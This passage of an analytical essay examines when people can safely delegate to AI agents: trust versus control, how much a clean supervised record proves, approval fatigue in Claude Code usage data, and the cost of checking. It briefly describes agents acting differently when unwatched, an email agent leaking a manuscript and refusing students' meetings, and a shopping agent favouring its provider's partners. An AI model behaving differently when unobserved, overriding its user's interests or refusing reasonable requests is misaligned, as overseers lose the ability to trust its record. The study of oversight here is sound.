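This measure is harsh because the agent could succeed with a flawed plan. In the credit card task, it got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome. He and colleagues also compared people's trust in the execution with whether the result was correct. On that fairer test, 64% to 66% of answers were calibrated, again with no significant difference between the groups. Some participants had found the plans convincing. One said the plans "looked fine", so they had mostly left them alone.

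**Results.** The table gives the percentage of participants in each group whose task came out right.

| Task | First plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
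| Book return flights | Correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

The averages do not differ significantly, but people's involvement improved results in some tasks and worsened them in others. In the currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one unless somebody split the step. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who reviewed the actions could correct it. In the alarm task, the agent's plan was correct, and people who edited it made the result significantly worse.

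Being able to edit the plan helped people with the currency task, but nearly nine in ten people with that option still got the wrong result. Newer agents would make fewer mistakes in their plans, so people would have less to correct, but they would have just as many chances to make a good plan worse.

The participants could not choose whether to use the agent, so the experiment cannot show whether control would have made them more willing to delegate. It does show that control can leave trust unchanged. People who took part in the planning were also less confident in the plan, and people who took part in the execution were less confident in the execution. They may have noticed more that could go wrong or doubted their own changes.

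### Does control replace trust or accompany it?

People may welcome control even when it doesn't make them trust the agent more. *Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) offers an explanation by distinguishing trust in the agent from the overall trust a person needs before relying on it. The common view that control begins where trust ends applies only to trust in the agent. Controls can make up for a lack of that trust, so that the person trusts the whole arrangement enough to delegate.

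Suppose that five in every hundred messages the email agent drafts are unacceptable. If the research leader reviews each message before it is sent and catches four of the five, only one gets out. She can reasonably trust the agent much more with her approval than without it. But if she gets tired and catches only one of the five, four get out, although the agent is just as good as before. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that control requires new forms of trust, including trust in the control itself and in whoever exercises it, and in this example the research leader has to trust her own attention.

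Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish controls that prevent mistakes by influencing the agent from controls that limit the damage after a mistake. A human secretary who knows that the leader reads every letter may write more carefully, so the control improves the secretary's work as well as catching errors. They say control can increase trust in the agent in this way, but can reduce it in other circumstances. An approval prompt mainly limits damage. It can make the leader feel safer about the arrangement while repeatedly reminding her that somebody thought the agent needed checking. The lower confidence of participants in He and colleagues' tasks fits this idea but does not prove it.

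If control only replaced trust, people would check an agent they doubted and stop checking once they trusted it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) provides data to test this prediction. Its 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, each watched seven short videos. For each video, they saw a question and an answer presented as coming from an AI system. After each answer, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar video, they would reject its help with a summary, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

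Across the 392 trials, people chose verification in 58.7%, rejection in 29.1% and full delegation in 12.2%. Chiatti and colleagues counted trust ratings of 3 and 4 as high, and people kept some control in 79.3% of the high-trust trials. That figure includes 26 rejections, in which people would have kept the task instead of supervising the system. But people were also more likely to choose verification when their trust was high (67% of trials) than when it was lower (48%).

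Trust still mattered. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a more trusting option were about 15 times higher, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). Only three of the 48 choices to delegate fully came with a trust rating below 3. Greater trust seems to have first led people to use the system with checks instead of rejecting it, and only later, if at all, to use it without checks. Even at the highest trust rating, participants chose verification 37 times and full delegation 27 times. Control therefore substituted for trust among people who were willing to use a system they doubted, but many people who did not doubt the system still chose to keep control.

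However, these were intentions for a future task. Participants never had to do the checking they said they would do, so choosing it took no effort, and a cautious middle option is easy to choose on a questionnaire. The trust ratings also followed a question about the order of events in a video, whereas the choice was about summarising one. Someone could reasonably trust a system with the first task and want to check its work on the second. Participants became somewhat more willing to delegate as the session went on, without a similar rise in trust. Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether this came from growing familiarity or fatigue.

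Half the participants also saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and events behind the answer. These participants were more willing to delegate than the others, after allowing for differences in trust, but the groups were small and the size of the effect is very uncertain. The diagram did not reliably bring people's willingness to delegate closer to their trust. As with the forecasting result, people may have been more willing to delegate because they had something they could change.

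### Having control, using it and believing in it

Having control seems to matter most for the decision to delegate. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose the model before they had adjusted any forecasts, and about as many chose it when they could move a forecast by two percentiles as when they could move it by ten. Louisa felt in control while the agent did most of the switching. Being able to step in was worth more to Louisa and to the participants than what they could have gained by doing it often.

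Using control can improve or worsen the results. It helped people who knew they would be doing the laundry, but it harmed people who rewrote a correct plan for setting an alarm. People who delegate because they can step in may not be good at stepping in, and nothing in these studies suggests that having the right to step in makes them better at it.

People can only decide whether to delegate based on the control they believe they have. In the forecasting experiments, that belief was accurate, because everyone who chose the model could adjust it exactly as the researchers had promised. None of the studies gave people a control that didn't work, so they can't show how much belief alone affects willingness to delegate. But if people hardly distinguish between being able to adjust a forecast by ten percentiles and by two, they may not look closely at how much a control can do. A company could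 then attract users with a stop button on an agent that finishes most jobs before anyone has read the first step. Similarly, the research leader might accept an agent because it holds each email for a minute before sending it, and then spend that minute on something else.

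## Does watching an agent show that it can be left alone?

A delegator who has watched an agent work without mistakes has some reason to stop watching, though often less than they think. A clean record can rule out frequent failures on similar tasks. Ruling out rare failures takes a very long record, and even a long record is poor evidence about harder tasks, a new version of the agent, or work that a person kept correcting. Experienced users of one programming agent let it run without approval more often than new users, but the data can't show how much of the difference comes from what they have learned about the agent.

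### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose the research leader reads her email agent's messages for a while and finds nothing wrong. She can use the rule of three to estimate how high the agent's failure rate could still be. If *n* independent tasks produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from the chance of a lucky streak. If the agent fails on each task with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

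(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. An agent with a higher failure rate than this would complete *n* tasks without a failure less than one time in twenty.

| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time the email agent takes to do them |
|---|---|---|
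| 30 | about 10% | 45 minutes |
| 300 | about 1% | 7.5 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 75 hours |

At forty messages an hour, the agent handles 320 in an eight-hour day. After one day with no bad messages, the research leader can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, but a rate of 1% would still mean three bad messages a day. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or one bad message every three days, she would have to check about 3,000 messages and find no bad ones, which would take 25 hours at thirty seconds each.

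A short record also isn't enough to tell a good agent from an excellent one. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 97% chance. The research leader would probably see a day without failures from either agent.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. She might accept it for drafts she will read anyway, but not for messages that could contain an unpublished manuscript.

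### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that every task gives the agent the same chance to fail, but some emails carry more risk than others. If one message in fifty asks for unpublished work, 300 messages handled without a failure include only six chances to leak a manuscript. The rule is inaccurate for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the chance of a leak each time someone asks. The research leader would have good evidence that the agent can handle ordinary mail but hardly any about the mistake she fears most.

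People also start giving agents different work. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. These figures describe all users together, but someone who made the same change would have seen the agent mainly repair code, and would now be relying on that record to trust it with live systems.

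Failures can also cluster. The email agent sent out the manuscript half a dozen times because of one misjudgement about who should see it. Three hundred messages to the same few correspondents in a quiet week are therefore fewer than 300 independent tests. Counting bad messages would not reveal the problem with the students, because each refusal was reasonable by itself.

When the provider replaces the model behind an agent, the old record describes a different system. The record probably still has some value, since a new model is usually better than the last one, but there is no formula for how many old tasks should count as much as one new task. The same applies if the research leader rewrites the instructions or gives the agent access to her calendar.

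A record can look clean because the reviewer missed some failures. If her detection rate, the share of failures she catches, is *d*, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean results rises to about 3/(*d* × *n*). A research leader who catches four bad messages in five can conclude from 300 apparently clean ones that the failure rate is below about 1.25%. If she is tired and catches only one in five, the bound is 5%. She also has to know her detection rate, which is hard to estimate because she doesn't know how many failures she missed.

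Her corrections can mislead her as well. Suppose she approves 300 messages but rewrites 15 of them first. Her correspondents receive 300 acceptable messages, although the agent wrote only 285. If she judges the agent by complaints, she will credit it with her own work. She can avoid this by keeping the agent's first drafts and counting the ones she changed. This is harder with an agent that works in many steps, because a programmer who stops one halfway through a bad approach never finds out whether it would have noticed the problem itself.

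### Good conduct under supervision has two explanations

Even a long, carefully checked record might not show how a human worker behaves when the supervisor is away. In an experiment published in 1958, the social psychologist Lloyd Strickland had participants supervise two subordinates and monitor one more than the other. The two did similar work with similar results, but participants trusted the closely watched one less, according to *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018). *To Build Trust, Cut Down on Surveillance* (Pfeffer) reports that when participants could choose whom to monitor more closely on a second task, they picked the one they had watched closely before. The subordinates were part of the experimental set-up, and neither had given any cause for suspicion.

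The participants' preference was partly reasonable. Suppose half of all workers are conscientious and always do good work, while the other half always do good work when watched but only one time in five when unwatched. If a supervisor sees good work from a watched worker, the chance that the worker is conscientious stays at 50%, because both kinds do good work when watched. If the worker was unwatched, the chance rises to 83%. The supervisor should therefore trust the unwatched worker more, but has no reason to trust the watched worker less than before.

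Watching the same person again is harder to defend as a way of finding out whom to trust, because it adds more of the same kind of evidence that couldn't settle the question the first time. An employee whose boss is always watching has no chance to show that the watching is unnecessary, which Pfeffer calls the paradox of surveillance.

Contracts can have a similar effect. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan in which people who saw others keep to a contract attributed this behavior to the contract, and so trusted them less than they might have.

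People can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into good behaviour under supervision. Schweitzer and colleagues had 80 pairs of people play at least ten rounds of a game for money. In each round, one player (the sender) had five points and could pass any number of them to the other (the receiver). The passed points quadrupled, and the receiver decided how many to send back. The sender saw the receiver's choice in only some rounds. For about half the pairs, both players knew beforehand which rounds the sender would see.

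In those pairs, receivers returned more than the sender had passed in 88% of watched rounds but only 35% of unwatched ones. Senders didn't adjust, passing points in 94% of watched rounds and 83% of unwatched ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They made an average profit of more than 80% on the points they passed in watched rounds, and roughly broke even or lost points in unwatched ones.

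The more good behaviour senders saw in watched rounds, the more points they passed in unwatched ones. They passed an average of 2.3 of their five points when they had seen no good behaviour, and over 4.5 when they had seen it more than 13 times. They might have kept passing points just to avoid offending their partners, so the researchers asked senders in a second study to predict what the receivers would do. Their predictions for unwatched rounds were too optimistic, and became more so as they saw more good behaviour in watched ones.

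The two experiments are compatible. Strickland's participants had two subordinates to compare, which made the difference in supervision easy to notice. A sender in the money game had only one partner, and the most vivid information about that partner came from the watched rounds. Most people who delegate to an AI agent are in the sender's position, with one agent and a record of what it did under their supervision, so they may be more likely to trust it too much than too little.

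### Which of these doubts apply to machines

A paper mill's automatic controller behaves the same way whether or not an operator is watching. If the operator watches without intervening, the watched hours are a fair sample of the unwatched ones, provided conditions are similar. Strickland's supervisors could never assume this about a person, who might work harder when watched to protect a reputation and work less when alone. In this respect, a simple machine is easier to judge.

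People may not be able to assume that an AI agent will behave the same way when left alone as it does when watched. The agent may have information about its supervision, for instance if its instructions state that a person will approve each message. If its behaviour depends on that information, its record under approval is poor evidence of how it would act without approval. This could happen without any scheming, for example if the agent checks a recipient's address less carefully when its instructions imply that it should finish quickly without help.

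The problem of two explanations does apply fully when the overseer intervenes as well as watching. A good result could come from the agent or from the person correcting it, as with the 15 rewritten emails. Pfeffer describes a related bias that he and the psychologist Robert Cialdini called the "faith in supervision" effect. Observers tend to rate work more highly if they think a supervisor controlled it, even when it is identical to work done with less supervision. Someone who approves every email could likewise overestimate how much the approvals help, and so be slow to stop even if the agent had been reliable from the start.

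Unannounced checks remove part of the difficulty. In the other half of the money game, receivers didn't know which rounds the sender would see, so they couldn't save their good behaviour for those rounds. A research leader who picks messages at random after the agent has finished them gets a sample that her own corrections haven't affected. This is safe only for messages that are still in a drafts folder or that would do little harm if wrong.

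### People watch less once they trust

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray studied operators of a simulated industrial plant who could leave a process to automatic control or run it by hand. The operators used the automation they trusted, rejected what they distrusted, and monitored the automation less the more they trusted it.

That is a sensible way to divide one's attention, but it limits what operators learn about the automation. Those who trust it too much watch it less, so they have fewer chances to discover their mistake, while those who trust it too little run the plant by hand and don't see how well it would have done. Both groups can stay wrong for a long time. Operators learn the most by keeping the automation running and watching it, but the work of watching may leave them little better off than if they had done the job by hand.

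The experiment also suggested that trust develops in stages, based first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In a replication, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), undergraduates ran a simulated pasteuriser under a similar procedure, and faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's replication atlas lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. The replication tested the order of the stages, so it does not directly count against the finding that people monitor less when they trust more.

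People playing for money show a similar pattern, at least when checking is expensive. In *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), 152 people played 12 rounds of a game in which one player decided whether to trust the other, then whether to check what the other had done with that trust. The second player never knew whether they had been checked. When checks were free, the first player always checked. When each check cost a third of what the first player would gain in a round if their trust was rewarded, they checked about half the time, often in the early rounds and only occasionally later.

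Participants trusted their partners just as much with half the information. Joint earnings were no lower, even after subtracting the cost of the checks, though the partners got a larger share. So an early run of good results may be enough for people to keep trusting someone, even if it is too short to justify that trust. The experiment's twelve rounds with a stranger were also far simpler than months of working with an agent whose tasks keep changing.

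Trust can rest on more than a record of results. Lee and See identify three bases for it, which they call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. Lee and See add that people fall back on trust when a system is too complex, or its circumstances too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely.

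A delegator who watches results learns mostly about performance. The agent that analysed the fruit flies performed well, and its shortcut became visible only when its process was examined. Process matters most for new tasks. If the research leader knows that her agent checks every attachment against a list of confidential files, she has some reason to trust it with a new correspondent. She could not get that reason from watching it send routine replies, however many it sent. A shopping agent that favours its provider's business partners has a problem of purpose, and its user could watch it buy good products for months without noticing.

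### What experienced users of a programming agent do

Usage records from Claude Code show how people's oversight changes with experience. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can turn off these prompts by choosing full auto-approval. Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

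Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they vet each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people keep supervising as they gain experience, but they do it differently.

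That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. Also, not every interruption is a response to a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort half a million interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they step in to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

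A low interruption rate could mean that the agent rarely needs correcting or that people aren't looking. Anthropic reads the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", which it is, but the rise doesn't show how many errors people missed. Someone would have to review a sample of uninterrupted turns and count the mistakes to find out.

Data from other companies' agents built on Claude raise a further doubt. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that the share is lower for complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come disproportionately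 from experienced users. If the first explanation is right, the lighter supervision is no evidence that the agent does complex tasks well.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions make it more reasonable for a user to look away, but only if the agent asks at the right moments. A later section considers how far people can rely on such questions.

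### Earned trust and other explanations

Auto-approval may have doubled because people learned from experience that the agent can be trusted. Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but the rise would also be gradual if each person switched abruptly at a different time, or if people were slowly losing patience with the prompts.

Part of the rise may come from Claude Code's default setting, which is manual approval. People who would have preferred auto-approval from the first day have to find the option and turn it on, as Anthropic acknowledges. As with the household tariff agent, a default can reduce the use of autonomy for reasons unrelated to trust.

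The people at the two ends of the curve also differ. The curve covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, someone would have had to start about five a day. Such people are unusually committed to the product, and they don't include anyone who tried it, distrusted it and gave up.

This could account for much of the change. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody changes their habits. If the first group were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, auto-approval would still rise from 20% among new users to 40% among those who reach 750 sessions. The first group might well be more likely to get there, since people who don't have to stop for prompts can run more sessions. The true effect is probably smaller than in this example, because some people surely do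 change their habits.

The model and the product have also usually improved in the months between a user's first session and the 750th. A user who then approves less by hand may have correctly noticed that the agent is better. In that case the trust is deserved, but the earlier sessions did little to establish it.

Habit could produce the same curve even if the agent didn't improve and the user learned nothing. People read approval prompts less carefully as they see more of them, and someone who has stopped reading them loses very little by turning them off. A later section covers this effect, called approval fatigue.

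Earned trust probably explains part of the change. Goeschl and Jarke's players also checked often at the start and less later, and they had no default setting to escape from. But the published figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Following the same people over time would help, especially after something goes wrong. Users whose trust comes from the agent's record should go back to approving actions after a serious failure or when starting an unfamiliar kind of task, while those who have only grown tired of the prompts would probably leave them off.

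Anthropic's June study has newer data on who makes decisions in Claude Code sessions, but it does not update the figures for approvals or interruptions. The newer data suggest that knowing the task matters as well as knowing the agent. A model rated users' expertise separately for each task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. Experts' instructions led to more actions than novices' did, but the gap shrinks after adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model used in the session. Each of the four steps from novice to expert is then associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 40%, far less than the raw difference. Experts' longer runs therefore seem to depend a lot on what they were working on and when.

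Experts also got better results. After similar adjustments, 15% of novice sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. People who know a task well may be able to leave an agent alone for longer because they can tell sooner when it has gone wrong. A novice wouldn't gain that ability by copying an expert's settings.

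### A forecast from the 1990s

In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997), the design researcher Donald Norman predicted that people would at first want to know everything an agent did for them, but that complete reports would annoy them once they trusted it. Designers should therefore let users reduce the feedback to a minimal level. He also thought people would always want the option of a full report, just as many like to review their bank records each month even though they seldom find an error.

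The growth in auto-approval only loosely fits the first half of the forecast. Norman was writing about feedback, which lets people monitor a system, whereas approval lets them control it. Someone who turns off the approval prompts may still read everything the agent displays as it works, and the interruptions suggest that some people read at least part of it. Like the tariff trials, this suggests that people may be more willing to stop giving permission than to stop receiving information.

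Norman set conditions that the usage figures don't measure. He wanted users to be confident that an agent would take no expensive or unwanted action without their explicit permission, and that they could trace what it had done and undo anything unwarranted. A user who auto-approves everything gives up the first protection and has to rely on being able to trace and undo the agent's actions.

A person who hardly ever finds an error on a bank statement can rely on the bank, but that confidence rests on more than the person's own checks. Millions of other customers look at their statements, auditors examine the accounts, and the law usually obliges the bank to correct its errors. Someone who has privately watched an agent complete 300 tasks has none of these safeguards unless the provider or an outside body supplies them.

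### Could people leave agents alone more than they do?

Anthropic concluded in February that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. If so, people are watching agents more than they need to. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies sell AI systems and benefit when customers use them more, though that doesn't make the claim wrong.

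One piece of evidence is how long Claude Code works before it stops. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole cause. That is reasonable, but other causes need not involve unused ability. Anthropic also mentions more ambitious tasks and product improvements, and a bigger task takes longer however closely someone supervises it. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within about six weeks.

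Anthropic's own employees provide stronger evidence. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in their Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Less intervention evidently didn't prevent better results, but the simplest explanation is that the agent improved, so it succeeded more often and needed less help. In that case, employees were responding sensibly to a better agent, and the figures don't show that they could have intervened even less. Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the number of interventions is an average over sessions in general.

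Anthropic also compares the longest turns with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic says the two durations measure different things, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and not the time the agent runs. The 50% success rate is a more serious problem for the overhang claim. An agent that completes half of its five-hour tasks is very capable, and someone who can easily test the results might be glad to let it try, but few people would leave it alone with work they had to rely on.

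Current agents are much more capable than the ones in these studies, so they could do more work without help. Whether people now watch them too closely still depends on how often the agents fail and how much harm the failures do. A direct test would randomly assign people to supervise an agent more or less closely on similar tasks, then measure both the harm done and the tasks completed. If less oversight did no extra harm over enough tasks, the closer oversight was limiting the agent unnecessarily.

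The case for an overhang is strongest where people can test the work and undo it. Claude judged only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models to be irreversible. That figure is less reassuring for a whole job than for a typical action. If the same share held for Claude Code, where each instruction leads to about ten actions, roughly one instruction in 12 would include an irreversible action.

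Anthropic warns that its findings come mostly from software, where people can run the code and compare versions before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. The research leader's email falls between these cases because she can read a draft in seconds but has no test to run on it. To tell whether the agent got it right, she may need to remember who the correspondent is and what her group has agreed to keep private.

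## How much of the benefit of delegation does oversight use up?

Oversight can use up a small part of the time delegation saves, or more than all of it. The share depends on how long a check takes compared with doing the task, how often the agent fails, how much harm a failure does and how many failures the reviewer catches. As agents improve, each check prevents less harm but takes just as long, so checking everything becomes harder to justify.

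### The case against relying on reactions

Baum and colleagues argue that a delegator can't keep control of an agent just by reacting to what it does. Their argument rests on two premises:

1. Reviewing each action takes away the autonomy that was the reason for using the agent.
2. Reviewing aggregate patterns is too coarse to prevent harm that builds up across many actions, because the pattern becomes visible only afterwards.

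They conclude that delegators also have to set terms before the agent starts work. A later section covers what those terms might be.

Reviewing each action removes the agent's autonomy, but not necessarily the whole benefit of delegating. If the research leader takes two minutes to write a message and 30 seconds to approve one, she still saves three quarters of her time when she approves every message. Baum and colleagues say that full review would eliminate the efficiency gain, but whether it does depends on how long review takes compared with doing the task.

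The premise is more convincing for agents that produce a lot of text. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents produce text six to nine times faster than an average adult reads. Someone who read all of it could not keep up with even one agent, though they might still finish sooner than if they wrote the code themselves.

The claim about aggregate patterns depends on whether the delegator can undo the harm. A summary would not let the research leader recall the manuscript, but the students would lose fewer meetings if the leader read one every day instead of every week.

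Reviewing only some of the messages can preserve most of the time saved. If she had reviewed just the attachments and the refusals sent to students, she would have stopped the manuscript and noticed the refusals, and would have needed to answer only a few prompts an hour. But to choose those messages, she would have had to know beforehand that confidentiality and students matter most, and she hadn't told the agent either of these things. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that reacting can't supply the standards for judging a whole run of actions. Partial review therefore works best for someone who has already done some of the advance thinking they recommend.

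That thinking also takes time. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires the delegator to inspect the agent's work regularly and keep revising the instructions, and that a person without support will fail at this in practice. Every arrangement therefore takes some of the delegator's time, and it is more useful to compare how much each one takes.

### When delegation is worth it

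Delegating a task pays if:

cost of doing it oneself > instructions + monitoring + repairs + expected harm from undetected failures

All of these have to be in the same unit, such as seconds of the delegator's time. Suppose the research leader spends an hour a week on instructions for the 1,600 messages that her agent handles. Five drafts in every hundred are unacceptable, and each one that goes out takes her half an hour to put right. If she checks the drafts, she catches four of the five and rewrites each in two minutes. For simplicity, assume she makes no mistakes in messages she writes herself.

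| Seconds per message | Writes it herself | Agent, no checks | Agent, every message checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Rewriting | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 90 | 18 |
| Total | 120 | 92 | 55 |

Checking an agent this unreliable is well worth the time. But if only one draft in 1,000 were unacceptable, an unchecked message would take about 4 seconds of her time on average, and a checked one about 33. Checking every message would then use up a quarter of the time she could have saved.

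Some tasks are too small to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues call this limit a complexity floor, below which the overhead of arranging and verifying the work can exceed the value of the task. For example, if the leader can type a refusal in 20 seconds but spends 30 seconds checking the agent's version, the task is below the floor.

There are some real measurements of these costs for longer tasks. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues, tested AI models on valuable tasks from real jobs, and estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through the figures. An expert takes 404 minutes on an average task, and reviewing a draft takes 109. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and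 redoes the whole task whenever the draft loses, the average time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises the figure to 1.39.

Redoing the whole task is a pessimistic assumption, because many poor drafts need only a small correction. If no draft needed fixing, the expert would work 3.56 times as fast. Newer models write better drafts, which moves the gain towards that figure, but even with instant drafts, an expert who reviews everything can't work more than about 3.7 times as fast, because the review alone takes 27% of the original time. The review time comes from people grading the work for the test, so someone checking a draft for their own use might be quicker or slower. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss a mistake.

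This limit gives people a growing reason to stop reviewing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, since verification needs scarce experts and sometimes a long wait for results. Its model predicts that people will deploy agents unverified rather than use them less, and that hidden risks will accumulate. *GDPval*'s figures show the incentive, since an expert who skipped the review would get a draft in 4.5 minutes instead of spending nearly two hours on it.

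### What one check is worth

A delegator doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. A single check pays if:

detection rate × probability of harm × loss > cost of the check

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of ten hours, and checking it takes 20 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the expected loss without a check is 36 seconds.

| | Reviewer who catches 90% | Reviewer who catches 15% |
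|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented per check | 32 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Cost of the check | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Net result | saves 12 seconds | wastes 15 seconds |
| Chance of harm at which checking breaks even | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 270 |

Over 1,000 actions, each reviewer spends more than five and a half hours checking. One prevents nine hours of expected loss and the other an hour and a half. The 15% rate is plausible, as it is close to what Anthropic measured in an experiment described in the next section.

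The careless reviewer could still do useful work by checking fewer messages. Suppose all the risk lies in the one message in fifty that asks for unpublished work. Each of those messages then has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the loss, so even a reviewer who catches only 15% of the bad ones prevents 270 seconds of loss, on average, with each 20-second check. Checking only those messages would prevent the same hour and a half of loss in under seven minutes of work. Choosing the right actions to check can therefore matter more than checking carefully, provided that the delegator or a reliable rule can identify them.

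The formula leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of checking. A reviewer who stops a good action by mistake causes a delay. If that happens once in 100 checks and each delay lasts five minutes, it adds an average of three seconds per check. But a check also gives some evidence of how reliable the agent is, and many people like making the final decision.

The result also depends on whose loss counts. If the ten-hour loss falls mostly on an employer and costs the employee only one hour, even the careful reviewer saves just three seconds of their own time with each 20-second check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict formally. In the model, rational workers choose whether to do a task by hand, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may find it best to delegate without checking, even when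 the employer gets worse results than it did before they had AI. A better AI system can make this worse, because it leads more of them to stop working by hand.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data from a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases alone and with an AI system's output. With the output, the clinician took about a third less time but got slightly fewer cases fully right (39.5% instead of 44.7%). The researchers attribute 91% of the remaining time to verification and infer that it caught only 9.3% of the AI system's errors. That estimate is very fragile because it rests on a difference of one case, since the AI system alone got 14 cases right and the clinician with its help got 15. The clinician also probably spent much of the "verification" time reading the X-ray as usual. The example shows how to put numbers into the model, but it is weak evidence about how well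 clinicians check AI output.

### When mistakes build on each other

So far, each action has stood alone. In that case, if all actions carry the same risk, the delegator should check all of them or none, since a check that pays once pays every time. The answer changes if an unreviewed mistake makes later ones more likely or more harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple formula for the average cost per action:

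*T* = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When *β* is zero, the delegator should review everything if *h* is greater than *c*, and otherwise nothing. When errors spread, the cheapest choice can lie in between:

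*a* = (*c*/*h* − 1) / 2*β*

If the harm is 30% of the cost of a review and *β* is 1.5, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78%, so the delegator should review about a fifth of them. If errors did not spread, no review would be worth its cost.

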